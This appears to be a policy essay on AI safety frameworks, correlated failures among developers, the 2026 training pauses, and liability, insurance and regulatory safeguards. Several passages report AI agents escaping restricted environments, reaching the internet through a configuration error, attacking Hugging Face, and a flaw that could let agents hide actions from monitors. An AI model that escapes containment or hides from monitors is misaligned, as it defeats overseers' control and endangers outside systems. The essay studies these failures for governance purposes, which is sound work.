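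The clauses that let developers loosen their own safeguards have become broader. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. From October 2024 it could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI had no such clause in 2023 but added one in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model it rated a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas its earlier rule had barred the release of any model rated above medium risk.

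In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a provision allowing weaker security if comparable public models had weaker security too.

The reasoning behind the clauses is sound in a simple case. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's model, a filter on one more model protects nobody. But to use the clause correctly, a developer has to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that developers struggle to assess even their own models, and that rivals keep some of their safeguards secret. A developer under commercial pressure may also be too ready to believe that its rivals are careless.

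Even with perfect information, removing the filter could increase the danger. The terrorist may not know which model is unprotected, may find it hard to use, or may get further by combining two models. Accidents are different because they become more common as more people use an unsafe model. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second model with the same fault harms the second developer's customers as well.

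OpenAI's clause includes some protection against a downward spiral. The company must rigorously confirm the rival's conduct, announce any change, show that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. If every developer followed this last rule, none could use the clause to drop below the least careful developer's safeguards, but all the others could settle just above that level.

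Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose four developers each relax their safeguards twice, and each step raises the total risk by 10% (an invented figure). Each developer can call its own step small, but after eight steps the total risk has more than doubled. Anthropic's current policy requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, to approve any report in which this kind of argument plays a major role. This means more people can object to a step at Anthropic, but nobody has to approve the total risk across the industry.

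### When every model has the same flaw

Marginal-risk clauses become more harmful as failures become more correlated. The three developers in the earlier example each have a 2% yearly chance of a severe failure, and we assume here that any one failure is enough to harm the public. A developer's marginal risk is how much the total risk would fall if the developer withdrew its model.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that at least one developer fails | Marginal risk of each developer | Part of the total that the three marginal risks cover |
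|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.9% | 1.9% | 98% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 95% |
| 50% | 3.9% | 1.0% | 74% |
| 100% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, all three models share one flaw and have no others. No single developer adds to the danger, because the flaw would do the same harm through the other two models. The chance of disaster is still 2% every year, and the three developers together could remove it.

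Suppose repairing the flaw costs each developer $40 million a year and the disaster would do $100 billion of damage. The three repairs would cost $120 million a year and prevent an average of $2 billion in annual damage. But they prevent nothing unless all three developers make them, so even a developer that cares about the public has no reason to pay unless it expects both of the others to pay too.

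With β at 10%, the marginal risks still cover 95% of the total, but the clauses are almost harmless only if a common failure does no more damage than a single one. If it does ten times as much damage, perhaps because no single developer can stop it by withdrawing its model, more than a quarter of the expected harm is not counted in any developer's marginal risk.

This argument does not apply to outages, because one sound system is enough to prevent the harm. When a shared flaw takes services offline, a developer that has fixed it stays up and can serve the others' customers, so its caution is worth more because the others have the flaw. The argument does apply to harms that one faulty system is enough to cause, and safety frameworks deal mostly with those.

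### The pauses of 2026

In response to its attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused certain tasks in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet, and added stricter controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

OpenAI paused more work in August, this time because of a test result. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By 18 August it had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's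 *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. Astra was on the market by 11 September, five weeks after the warning about its hacking abilities.

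The next stop came in September, when OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after another failure, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October.

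During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI's margin had therefore been smaller than its design implied, like that of the power plants that froze at temperatures they should have withstood. However, the company did not find an easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

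The agents also found a security flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that popular web software relies on. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have since released one. An attacker who found the flaw first could have used it against many companies at once, probably including other AI developers. OpenAI paid for the search and everyone who runs the software benefits, which is consistent with the third premise.

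Anthropic's best-dated stop was its halt to hacking tests on 23 July, during the review that uncovered the Irregular incidents.

### Did rivalry shorten the pauses?

The pauses show that a developer can stop while its rivals continue, which refutes the strongest version of the fourth premise. The premise as stated is only that rivalry gives developers more to lose by being cautious. A company with more to lose can still stop, but for less time than it otherwise would have.

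It is hard to judge how much OpenAI gave up by pausing for 11 days in September. Four developers brought out twelve releases in six weeks that autumn, an average of about three every 11 days. But the pause covered training and internal use, and customers could still buy OpenAI's existing services. If the company could use some of the idle machines to serve them, it lost even less. OpenAI also used the pause to repair its own security, which it would have had reason to do even without rivals. The pause is therefore weak evidence that a developer would stop for a danger that mostly threatened people outside the company.

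The August pause on Astra is better evidence of caution, because it was prompted by a test result rather than by harm Astra had already done. But it came less than a month after OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack, when any new incident would have been especially damaging. A developer that tightens safeguards only after accidents will be least prepared for a kind of failure that hasn't happened before.

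OpenAI's conduct suggests that it sees a disadvantage in pausing alone. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that chief executive Sam Altman told staff in September about a possible voluntary pause with rival developers. In November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits for the industry but did not say what the first should be, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. A developer that could pause at no disadvantage would have less need for its rivals to agree. But OpenAI might also want them to pause because it considers their models dangerous, so the proposals do not prove that it would have paused for longer if it had no rivals.

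Caution that continues after a pause may reduce output more than the pause itself. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If each task needs 20% more computing power, the same machines complete about 17% less work. Applying the monitoring all year to the work paused in September would therefore reduce output more than five times as much as the 11-day pause, which lost 3% of a year's work. Whether OpenAI keeps up the monitoring when its rivals do not do the same will be a better test of the fourth premise than another short pause.

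### Spare computing power

During its July 2026 outage, OpenAI had machines with spare capacity, but requests did not reach them. In September, the company ran short of capacity. Siddiqui reports that heavy use of Astra led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan so that existing subscribers would have enough capacity.

Turning away new customers is a sensible way to stop an overload, but it makes a service a poor backup for other services' customers. In the earlier example of three equal developers, each remaining developer needed room for 20% more customers even when most of the failed service's customers did not switch. A developer that is rationing its most expensive plan in an ordinary week is unlikely to have that much room. However, the freeze applied to one plan, so it does not show that OpenAI had no room.

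Training could provide a hidden reserve of computing capacity. A developer can interrupt training without cutting off customers, much as a grid operator pays some factories to use less power in a shortage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI can now stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of the instruction. OpenAI presented this as a safety measure. To serve customers from those machines, it would also have to load a different model onto them and direct traffic there, which takes longer and can go wrong, as the July outage showed.

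Nobody outside the companies can tell how often one AI service has overloaded another. Claude had errors while users were leaving ChatGPT over a defence agreement, and the influx may have caused them. Anthropic would have to publish how many requests it received each minute and how many it could serve to confirm this. The same figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI would help settle whether the outages of 3 September 2026 included a cascade.

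### Fallback models and staff

Anthropic's policy does not require the company to keep an older model ready or computing power idle, and its risk reports do not have to cover either. Anthropic may hold such reserves anyway for commercial reasons, but the reports may not include how many customers an older model could serve or when Anthropic last tested switching to it. An older model still on sale is not necessarily a reserve, because its machines may already be busy.

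Developers' incident plans are easier to find than counts of the staff available to carry them out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, includes a procedure for serious safety incidents that runs from detection to external reporting. How well it works depends on whether enough people are free to follow it, particularly if several incidents happen at once. In August, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained.

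How quickly a developer responds depends more on noticing a problem than on stopping it. In August, OpenAI described a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If a person then has to give the order to stop, the 35 seconds that follow the order add little to the delay. By comparison, the faulty CrowdStrike update did its damage in little more than an hour. OpenAI has since automated one part of this process, so that work stops without a person's order if its monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet.

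That safeguard works only if the monitors see what the model does. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. The Straits Times reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

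## Liability and insurance when losses arrive together

In the three-developer example, a fallback model costs $40 million a year and halves the loss from a joint failure. A developer that bears only $10 billion of a $100 billion joint failure has too little reason to keep one. Liability raises the developer's share by making it pay for other people's losses. Counting joint failures alone, the fallback model pays for itself once the developer's loss reaches $40 billion, because halving that loss saves $20 billion, and a 0.2% annual chance of saving that much is worth $40 million a year.

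Courts could miss that figure even if they made the developers pay for all the damage. When all three fail together, a court may split the damages equally. One developer's fallback model would then reduce its own share by about $17 billion, which is worth $33 million a year to that developer. None of the three would buy it, although it would save them $100 million a year together. A court could avoid this by charging less to a developer whose fallback model had worked.

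Contracts remove much of what developers would otherwise owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, an American research organisation. A business that pays $1 million a year and loses $50 million when the model fails could recover at most $1 million. Other developers offer similar terms, though several protect customers against copyright claims. People who never signed a contract can still sue. In Britain, for example, they must usually prove negligence, and nobody has settled what reasonable care means for an AI company.

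Some harms would also exceed anything a developer could pay. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) illustrates the possible scale of an AI disaster with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A $100 billion joint failure would ruin a developer with $40 billion whether or not it kept the fallback model, so liability gives it no reason to do so.

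Insurance could restore the incentive, because an insurer charges for a risk every year, before any disaster. But a developer has no reason to insure against damages it would never have to pay, and insurers have good reasons not to offer that cover.

### Why correlation makes cover expensive

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim (invented figures), so expected claims are $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, they exceed $20 million less than once in 600 years. If all the firms use one AI model, and it fails in 1% of years, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

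Whatever premiums don't cover has to come from investors, who could lose it. If they want 8% a year for taking that risk, on top of what the money earns in safe investments, then

premiums = expected claims + 8% × (money needed − premiums)

| | Independent claims | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10m | $10m |
| Money needed | $20m | $1,000m |
| Yearly premium per firm | about $10,700 | about $83,300 |

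Each firm's chance of a claim is the same in both columns, but insurance costs nearly eight times as much when all the firms depend on the same model.

A weaker correlation between losses can be more dangerous because insurers can ignore it. Regulators typically require an insurer to hold enough money to cover the worst year in 200, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. If only a tenth of the risk comes from the shared model, the year with $1 billion in losses happens once in 1,000 years and falls outside that requirement. The insurer could hold less than $20 million, charge roughly what it would for independent claims, and go bankrupt the first time the model failed. Its low premiums would also give firms no reason to use different models.

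An insurer can pass some of the risk to reinsurers, which insure other insurers and also cover hurricanes and earthquakes around the world. Reinsurers could manage a $1 billion AI loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that private insurers could absorb catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. The $100 billion joint failure would far exceed that. AI risk may also be harder to spread than hurricane risk, because insurers own shares and AI companies account for much of the stock market's recent growth. A disaster that led to large claims could also reduce the value of insurers' investments on the same day.

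### The market in 2026

Many insurers have prepared to stop covering AI. CSIS reports that by April 2026, American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies, and that more than 60 insurance groups filed for such exclusions that year. W.R. Berkley's exclusion bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because the person suing it merely alleged that it used AI. But insurers might not use every exclusion they are allowed to. AIG, for instance, said it had no current plans to apply its own.

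According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026 comes from silent coverage, meaning older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Nobody charged for this risk or counted how many policies depend on the same model. Three developers supply over 80% of the market for the underlying models, so one faulty model could lead to claims on thousands of policies. Fewer policies would face claims if businesses kept a second developer's model ready.

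A few insurers sell AI-specific policies, with limits of up to $25–50 million. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), requires customers to meet a safety standard and pass outside tests every quarter. Insurers guard against correlated claims mainly by keeping limits low and excluding large failures at the companies that supply the models. In beta-factor terms, they insure the independent part of the risk and leave the common-cause part with their customers. The exclusion is hard to enforce because the insurer must establish whether the developer's model or the customer's software caused the loss.

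The developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, whereas Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a single copyright settlement. Both have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. A captive sets money aside, but no outsider shares the loss or checks the developer's work.

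Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, insurance law scholars whom CSIS cites, expect worries about insuring AI to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they think a separate market will develop as it did for cyber-attacks. AIUC, which led the work on *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, would profit from such a market. CSIS's sponsor, Fathom, promotes a system of independent AI checks that the CSIS paper recommends. Both therefore have an interest in presenting the insurance gap as serious. But Abraham and Sharkey's argument is more convincing for ordinary claims than for joint failures, which the new policies largely exclude. The cyber market also took about 20 years to mature.

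### When insurers have reduced harm

Insurance can pay for harm without preventing any. It can even increase it, because an insured company has less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites strong evidence that car insurance had this effect. Insurers reduce harm overall only if the precautions they encourage outweigh the carelessness they cause.

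Workplace safety is one of insurers' successes. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout (2026) describes how American laws in the 1910s made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though better technology contributed too.

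Cyber insurance has a worse record. According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. Trout adds that some insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduced the company's liability but made it harder to fix the weakness.

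*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also by Trout, who works for AIUC, finds that insurers reduce harm most when they cover rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, know the industry well and have a few large customers. Clear, strict liability helps because it leaves lawyers less room to dispute claims and makes safety engineers a better investment.

These conditions point towards one specialised insurer for all the leading developers. It could pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone. The $50 million research project in the earlier example would save an insurer of all three developers $90 million in claims, so the insurer would gain by funding it. But it would also apply the same standards to all of them, so if its tests missed a fault, they would miss it at every developer.

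A specialised insurer would also have to estimate the chance of events that have never happened. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which Trout reports was of the right order of magnitude. A government report had estimated one per 20,000. But with a hundred reactors, the insurers' rate means one incident every four years, so they could soon check their estimate. An insurer of three AI developers would have no comparable record of joint failures and would depend on tests of the models.

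### Compulsory cover

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Suppose a developer had to insure against the full $100 billion loss from a joint failure. The expected claims would be $200 million a year, and a fallback model would reduce them to $100 million. If the insurer lowered the premium accordingly, the developer would save far more than the $40 million the fallback model costs. Compulsory insurance can therefore prevent harm, but only if the insurer checks that the fallback model works and lowers the premium for it.

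No insurer could sell a policy that large, however. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts the upper limit of commercial cover at about $20 billion. An insurer that had sold a $20 billion policy would have no reason to charge less for a fallback model that cut the damage from $100 billion to $50 billion, because it would pay the full $20 billion either way. It would still have reason to charge less for longer testing that halved the chance of a joint failure, because expected claims would fall from $40 million a year to $20 million.

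Trout replies that even crude premiums, based only on a developer's size and how widely its models are used, help by making rapid growth more expensive. But they don't distinguish a careful developer from a careless one of the same size. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore recommends an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophes and encourages a specialised insurer. The requirement would ban developers from using captive insurers to meet it.

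### Industry pools and the nuclear model

The American nuclear industry shares losses that would be too large for one company. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now runs until 2065, ordinary insurers pay the first part of the damage from an accident. All the reactor operators together pay the next part, and the government is the backstop for losses beyond that. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the insurers' part at about $500 million and the operators' at about $13 billion. The operators' part rises with inflation, so it may now be larger.

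Operators pay into their layer only after an accident. Congress added this arrangement in 1975, giving each operator a financial reason to care about the others' safety. Yet *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that operators did not form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, or an effective body to police themselves until after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. By then they had also begun paying premiums in advance. The accident and the regular premiums seem to have had more effect than the possibility of having to pay after some future accident.

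CSIS proposes similar layers for AI, with the government paying only after developers and their insurers have paid their part. But a reactor accident usually happens at one site, so the other operators can still pay, whereas a common flaw could cause losses for every AI developer in the pool at once. Suppose three developers have $40 billion each. If one of them causes $100 billion of harm, the other two can cover the remaining $60 billion. If all three cause $100 billion of harm each, they owe $300 billion but have only $120 billion in total, so pooling their money doesn't cover the shortfall.

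Only someone outside the industry can fill that gap, which is the main reason for involving the government. The danger is moral hazard, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites evidence that moral hazard increased under the federal terrorism insurance programme created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The paper also argues that governments can't credibly rule out a rescue anyway, so they do better to commit in advance and demand security measures or payment in return. The Price-Anderson system has earned the government a modest net income.

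A backstop of this kind pays victims, but it prevents harm only if the government enforces its safety conditions or charges safer developers less. Congress would also have to define precisely which events qualify, to avoid disputes like the one between the drug company Merck and its insurers. They fought over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyber-attack, and settled only in 2024.

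### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond can pay out even if every developer is bankrupt. Investors put money into a trust and receive interest. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the money goes towards the claims. Otherwise the investors get it back when the bond ends.

This is expensive because the full amount has to sit in the trust. Suppose a $1 billion bond covers a joint failure with a 0.2% yearly chance, and investors want 5% a year (an invented figure) on top of safe interest and their expected loss. The expected loss is $2 million a year, but the cover costs $52 million a year. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Investors might want a higher return for AI risk, because an AI disaster could also lower the value of their shares.

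Supporters hope the price of such bonds would show how likely investors think a disaster is, but investors know much less about the models than the developers do, so someone would first have to pay for an expert assessment. The price could encourage caution if each developer issued its own bond and safer developers paid less. A bond that covers an industry-wide failure gives any one developer little reward for being careful, so its main use is to pay for harm.

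### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which rivals pay any damages a failed developer cannot. Each rival's share would depend on how risky it is, estimated from measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. Friedman expects developers to respond by monitoring one another and sharing safety tools.

If each of the three developers has $40 billion and one causes a failure that does $100 billion of harm, the other two would owe $30 billion apiece to cover the remaining $60 billion. In the three-developer example, each rival has a 1.8% yearly chance of a severe failure that doesn't come from the common cause. Its failures would cost each of the others an average of about $540 million a year. Halving that rival's risk would be worth $270 million a year to each of them, enough to pay for extensive inspection.

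A developer might take more risks if it knew that its rivals would cover its liabilities. Friedman proposes that rivals pay only after the failed developer has spent everything it has. This largely removes the added incentive to take risks, since the developer loses as much as it would without the scheme. But Friedman also considers exceptions to keep an especially valuable developer in business, and these would restore that incentive.

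Shared liability does less to prevent failures caused by a flaw that all the developers have. If the flaw ruins them all at once, none can pay for the others, and each would have lost everything even without the scheme. The scheme therefore encourages developers to prevent one another's separate failures but gives them little extra reason to remove a common flaw, although inspecting a rival might reveal one. The nuclear industry's experience after 1975 also suggests that developers may not start inspecting one another until after an accident. And as Friedman acknowledges, the scheme has little effect if courts rarely find developers liable.

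### Charging for near misses

Ordinary damages depend on actual harm, so a company pays little for an accident that almost became a disaster. In the summer of 2026, AI models broke out of their tests in incidents that, according to CSIS, caused no substantial harm. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power for shared defences, but it had no contract with OpenAI and little leverage.

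The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that when an AI system causes harm, the damages should increase for each contributing factor that warns of a worse disaster, such as the system deceiving people or resisting its owner's control. If each factor doubled the damages, a developer would owe $32 million for $1 million of harm with five such factors. With the formula fixed in advance, courts would not have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. But the multiplier may bear little relation to the real danger.

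The legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond the harm done, to make a company pay for the catastrophe it risked. If a developer with $40 billion alone owed the $100 billion from a joint failure, it could not pay $60 billion of it. With a 0.2% chance of a joint failure each year, the unpaid harm would average $120 million a year. If the same carelessness also caused a smaller accident once in 100 years, adding $12 billion to the damages for each smaller accident would charge the developer that $120 million a year on average, while it still had the money to pay.

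This also rewards reserves, which ordinary liability fails to do for harms that exceed the company's worth. If the fallback model reduced the possible damage to $50 billion, the unpaid part would fall to $10 billion and the punitive damages to $2 billion. The developer would save $100 million a year, the same amount society gains, and would keep the fallback model. Of these proposals, Weil's does the most to prevent joint failures, at least if courts can estimate the danger and smaller accidents come first.

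Both conditions may fail, because judges would have to put a probability on something that has never happened, and the worst disaster could arrive without a smaller one before it. Large, unpredictable awards also make liability harder to insure, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that some proposals would limit or ban punitive damages for that reason.

Developers would also have more reason to hide near misses, or not to look for them. Anthropic discovered its intrusions into real companies' systems only because it reviewed its own test records. Suppose a developer finds a near miss that would cost it $12 billion if it came to light, and there is a 10% chance that anyone else will discover it. Staying silent would cost the developer $1.2 billion on average, so the law would have to offer a discount of more than 90% to make disclosure worthwhile, which would remove most of the incentive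 to prevent the accident. If the law instead made the penalty for concealment ten times as large, the developer would owe $120 billion, three times what it has.

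## Required margins, paid reserves and agreements among rivals

Liability makes a developer pay after a failure, when it may no longer have the money. Before a failure, a government can require a safety margin or pay for one, and developers can agree among themselves to keep one.

### The EU's rule on safety margins

The European Union has written a safety margin into its rules for advanced AI. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice finalised in July 2025, covers the most capable general-purpose models. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives signatories a recognised way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

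A developer that signs divides each serious risk into tiers according to what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then judges whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, or that people will get round the safeguards. If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it may not go on developing, selling or using the model until it has dealt with the problem.

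The rule sets no figure for the margin. Each developer chooses its own and describes it to the EU's AI Office before release, along with the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. In METR's (2025) template for these documents, developers apply margins "based on uncertainty levels", so a developer that trusts its tests less should keep a larger margin. But two developers with equally dangerous models and equal doubts about their tests could still report very different margins, and the AI Office would have no common unit for comparing them.

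Much therefore depends on the people who read the reports. The experts who led the drafting wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and expected the strictest rules to apply to 5–15 developers, which would mean at least six or seven staff per developer. They also warned that the Act's threshold for computing power used in training could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

### State laws and outside audits

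Anthropic backed transparency bills in California (SB 53), New York (RAISE) and Illinois (SB 315), according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that transparency was no longer enough. He called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and for an agency that could block or withdraw a model. His proposal would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research.

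Disclosure lets outsiders check whether a developer keeps its promises, but the developer can make them easier to keep by promising less. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law alongside its own safety policy. A critic cited in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, calls the framework weaker than the policy and says that it contains nothing binding on models used only inside the company. An audit against a developer's own plan has the same problem, so audits guarantee a safety margin only if someone other than the developer sets its size.

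### Bank-style rules for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes rules based on Basel III for the models that developers use internally, often before release. A government body would collect reports of dangerous abilities and security breaches and pass them to expert groups with plans ready. Three measures would determine how large a buffer each model needs.

The first is effective compute-at-risk:

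C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A is the model's freedom to act by itself, and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry so far.

The second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Hours count for more when the testers are independent or have deeper access. With Mehta's placeholder weights, 1,000 hours of testing by a fully independent team count as 1,000 if the team can examine the model's internals, but as 200 if it can only send the model questions. The third measure, also scored from 0 to 1, is how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations.

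A model that scores high on the first measure or low on the others would need more isolation from networks, a slower rollout and more audits. The table shows how Mehta translates six parts of bank regulation.

| Bank rule | Proposed equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| More capital for riskier assets | More testing and stronger controls for riskier models |
| Surcharge for the most important banks | Strictest rules for the developers and computing suppliers that matter most |
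| Higher buffers in booms | Tighter controls when AI abilities are improving unusually fast |
| Standard public disclosures | Published computing use, test results and incident counts |
| Plans for closing a failed bank | Plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model |
| Central banks' technical expertise | A government unit able to check developers' claims |

Mehta lists seven ways the scheme could fail. Developers could capture the regulator, or a government could abuse its access to spy on them or punish those it dislikes. The cost of compliance could shut out small firms. Some countries might not take part, and strict rules could slow useful research or drive it underground. Developers might also race to finish a model before tighter rules apply. Finally, they could game the measures, which Mehta considers the most important failure structurally. Banks did this by choosing favourable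 assumptions about their own risks, so regulators now require a bank's risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the standard calculation. Mehta suggests standard tables for A and R, which outside auditors would check.

Even honestly reported scores could miss a danger shared by all developers, because A and R compare each model with the industry's leader. If every developer doubled its models' freedom to act at the same time, no value of A would change. Mehta's scheme separately tracks model size and whether models cross a danger threshold, so the regulator would still see those changes. But an absolute scale would make it easier to detect a rise in risk across all developers at once.

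Another weakness is that the formula would have rated the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July as almost harmless. Their test environment was supposed to be isolated, so R would have been close to zero. Mehta proposes a minimum R for any highly capable model, but this would help only if the minimum were high enough to account for a possible escape.

### Whether caution can have a ratio

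A bank's capital ratio compares money with money, and each dollar lost uses up a dollar of capital. Hours of testing do not offset computing power in this way, so nobody could say whether 1,000 weighted hours for every unit of compute-at-risk was more than enough or far too little. Mehta acknowledges that the scheme could give false assurance and wants to try the measures in voluntary exercises first.

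A regulator therefore can't yet set a meaningful ratio for caution as a whole, but it could set minimums for the parts that are easy to count, such as days of waiting. In November 2026, Anthropic announced an experimental 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. During the wait, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of about 60–90 days for significantly more powerful models. Any inspector can check whether 14 days have passed, but the wait makes a failure less likely only if someone uses it to look for flaws.

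### One scenario for every developer

Regulators could also test AI developers as they test banks, by putting the same scenario to all of them and adding up the results. Suppose three developers each serve 100 customers, have capacity for 120, and rent 36 of that from the same data-centre company (invented figures). If one developer loses those machines, it can still serve 84 customers, and its rivals have room for the other 16. But if all three lose the machines on the same day, 48 customers can't be served. A regulator that assessed each developer separately would miss this shortfall, because each could count on its rivals' spare capacity.

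Limiting how much a developer depends on any one supplier would help if the limit took spare capacity into account. A developer that needs capacity for 100 and has capacity for 120 can survive the loss of any supplier only if it rents no more than 20 from each, so it needs at least six suppliers. With three equal suppliers, it needs capacity for 150. Few companies can provide computing power on this scale, and Google would have to move much of Gemini's work off its own machines. A regulator could instead require every developer to be able to survive the loss of any one supplier, and let each choose between more suppliers and more capacity.

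### Paying for reserves

A requirement leaves the cost with the developer, whereas a capacity payment moves it to whoever funds the scheme. The theory behind electricity's capacity payments can be used to calculate the payment in the three-developer example. The fallback model costs $40 million a year and saves its owner an average of $10 million a year in joint failures. If a price cap limits scarcity revenue to $5 billion in a joint failure, that revenue averages another $10 million a year. The owner is still $20 million a year short, so it needs a payment of that amount. In return, society gets protection worth $100 million a year.

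On the earlier figures, a second fallback model would be worth paying for, but not a third. If the two owners split the $5 billion in scarcity revenue, each would need $25 million a year.

The payment is wasted if a developer would have kept the model anyway. In the earlier example, the model also saved its owner $36 million a year in losses from failures that hit that owner alone. A developer with no cheaper protection against those failures needs no payment. An auction could reveal which developers need less, but with only three bidders, they might all ask for too much.

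A buyer could pay for computing power and response teams as well as fallback models. The computing power could include machines that normally train models, if the developer could switch them over quickly enough. To test a response team, the buyer could plant a harmless fault without warning and time the repair. The buyer would also have to check that the team had not promised help to several developers, who would all need it at once in a joint failure.

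Regular tests would deter cheating better than fines after a disaster. A developer that took the $20 million a year and kept no fallback model would face a joint failure only about once in 500 years, so the fine would have to be $10 billion to make cheating unprofitable. With a reliable surprise test every year, withholding that year's payment would be enough.

The tests also have to establish whether the fallback model would survive a failure with a common cause. If it works in 50% of joint failures, it is worth $50 million a year to society, which is still more than it costs. If it works in fewer than 40% of them, it isn't worth buying.

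### Agreements to slow down

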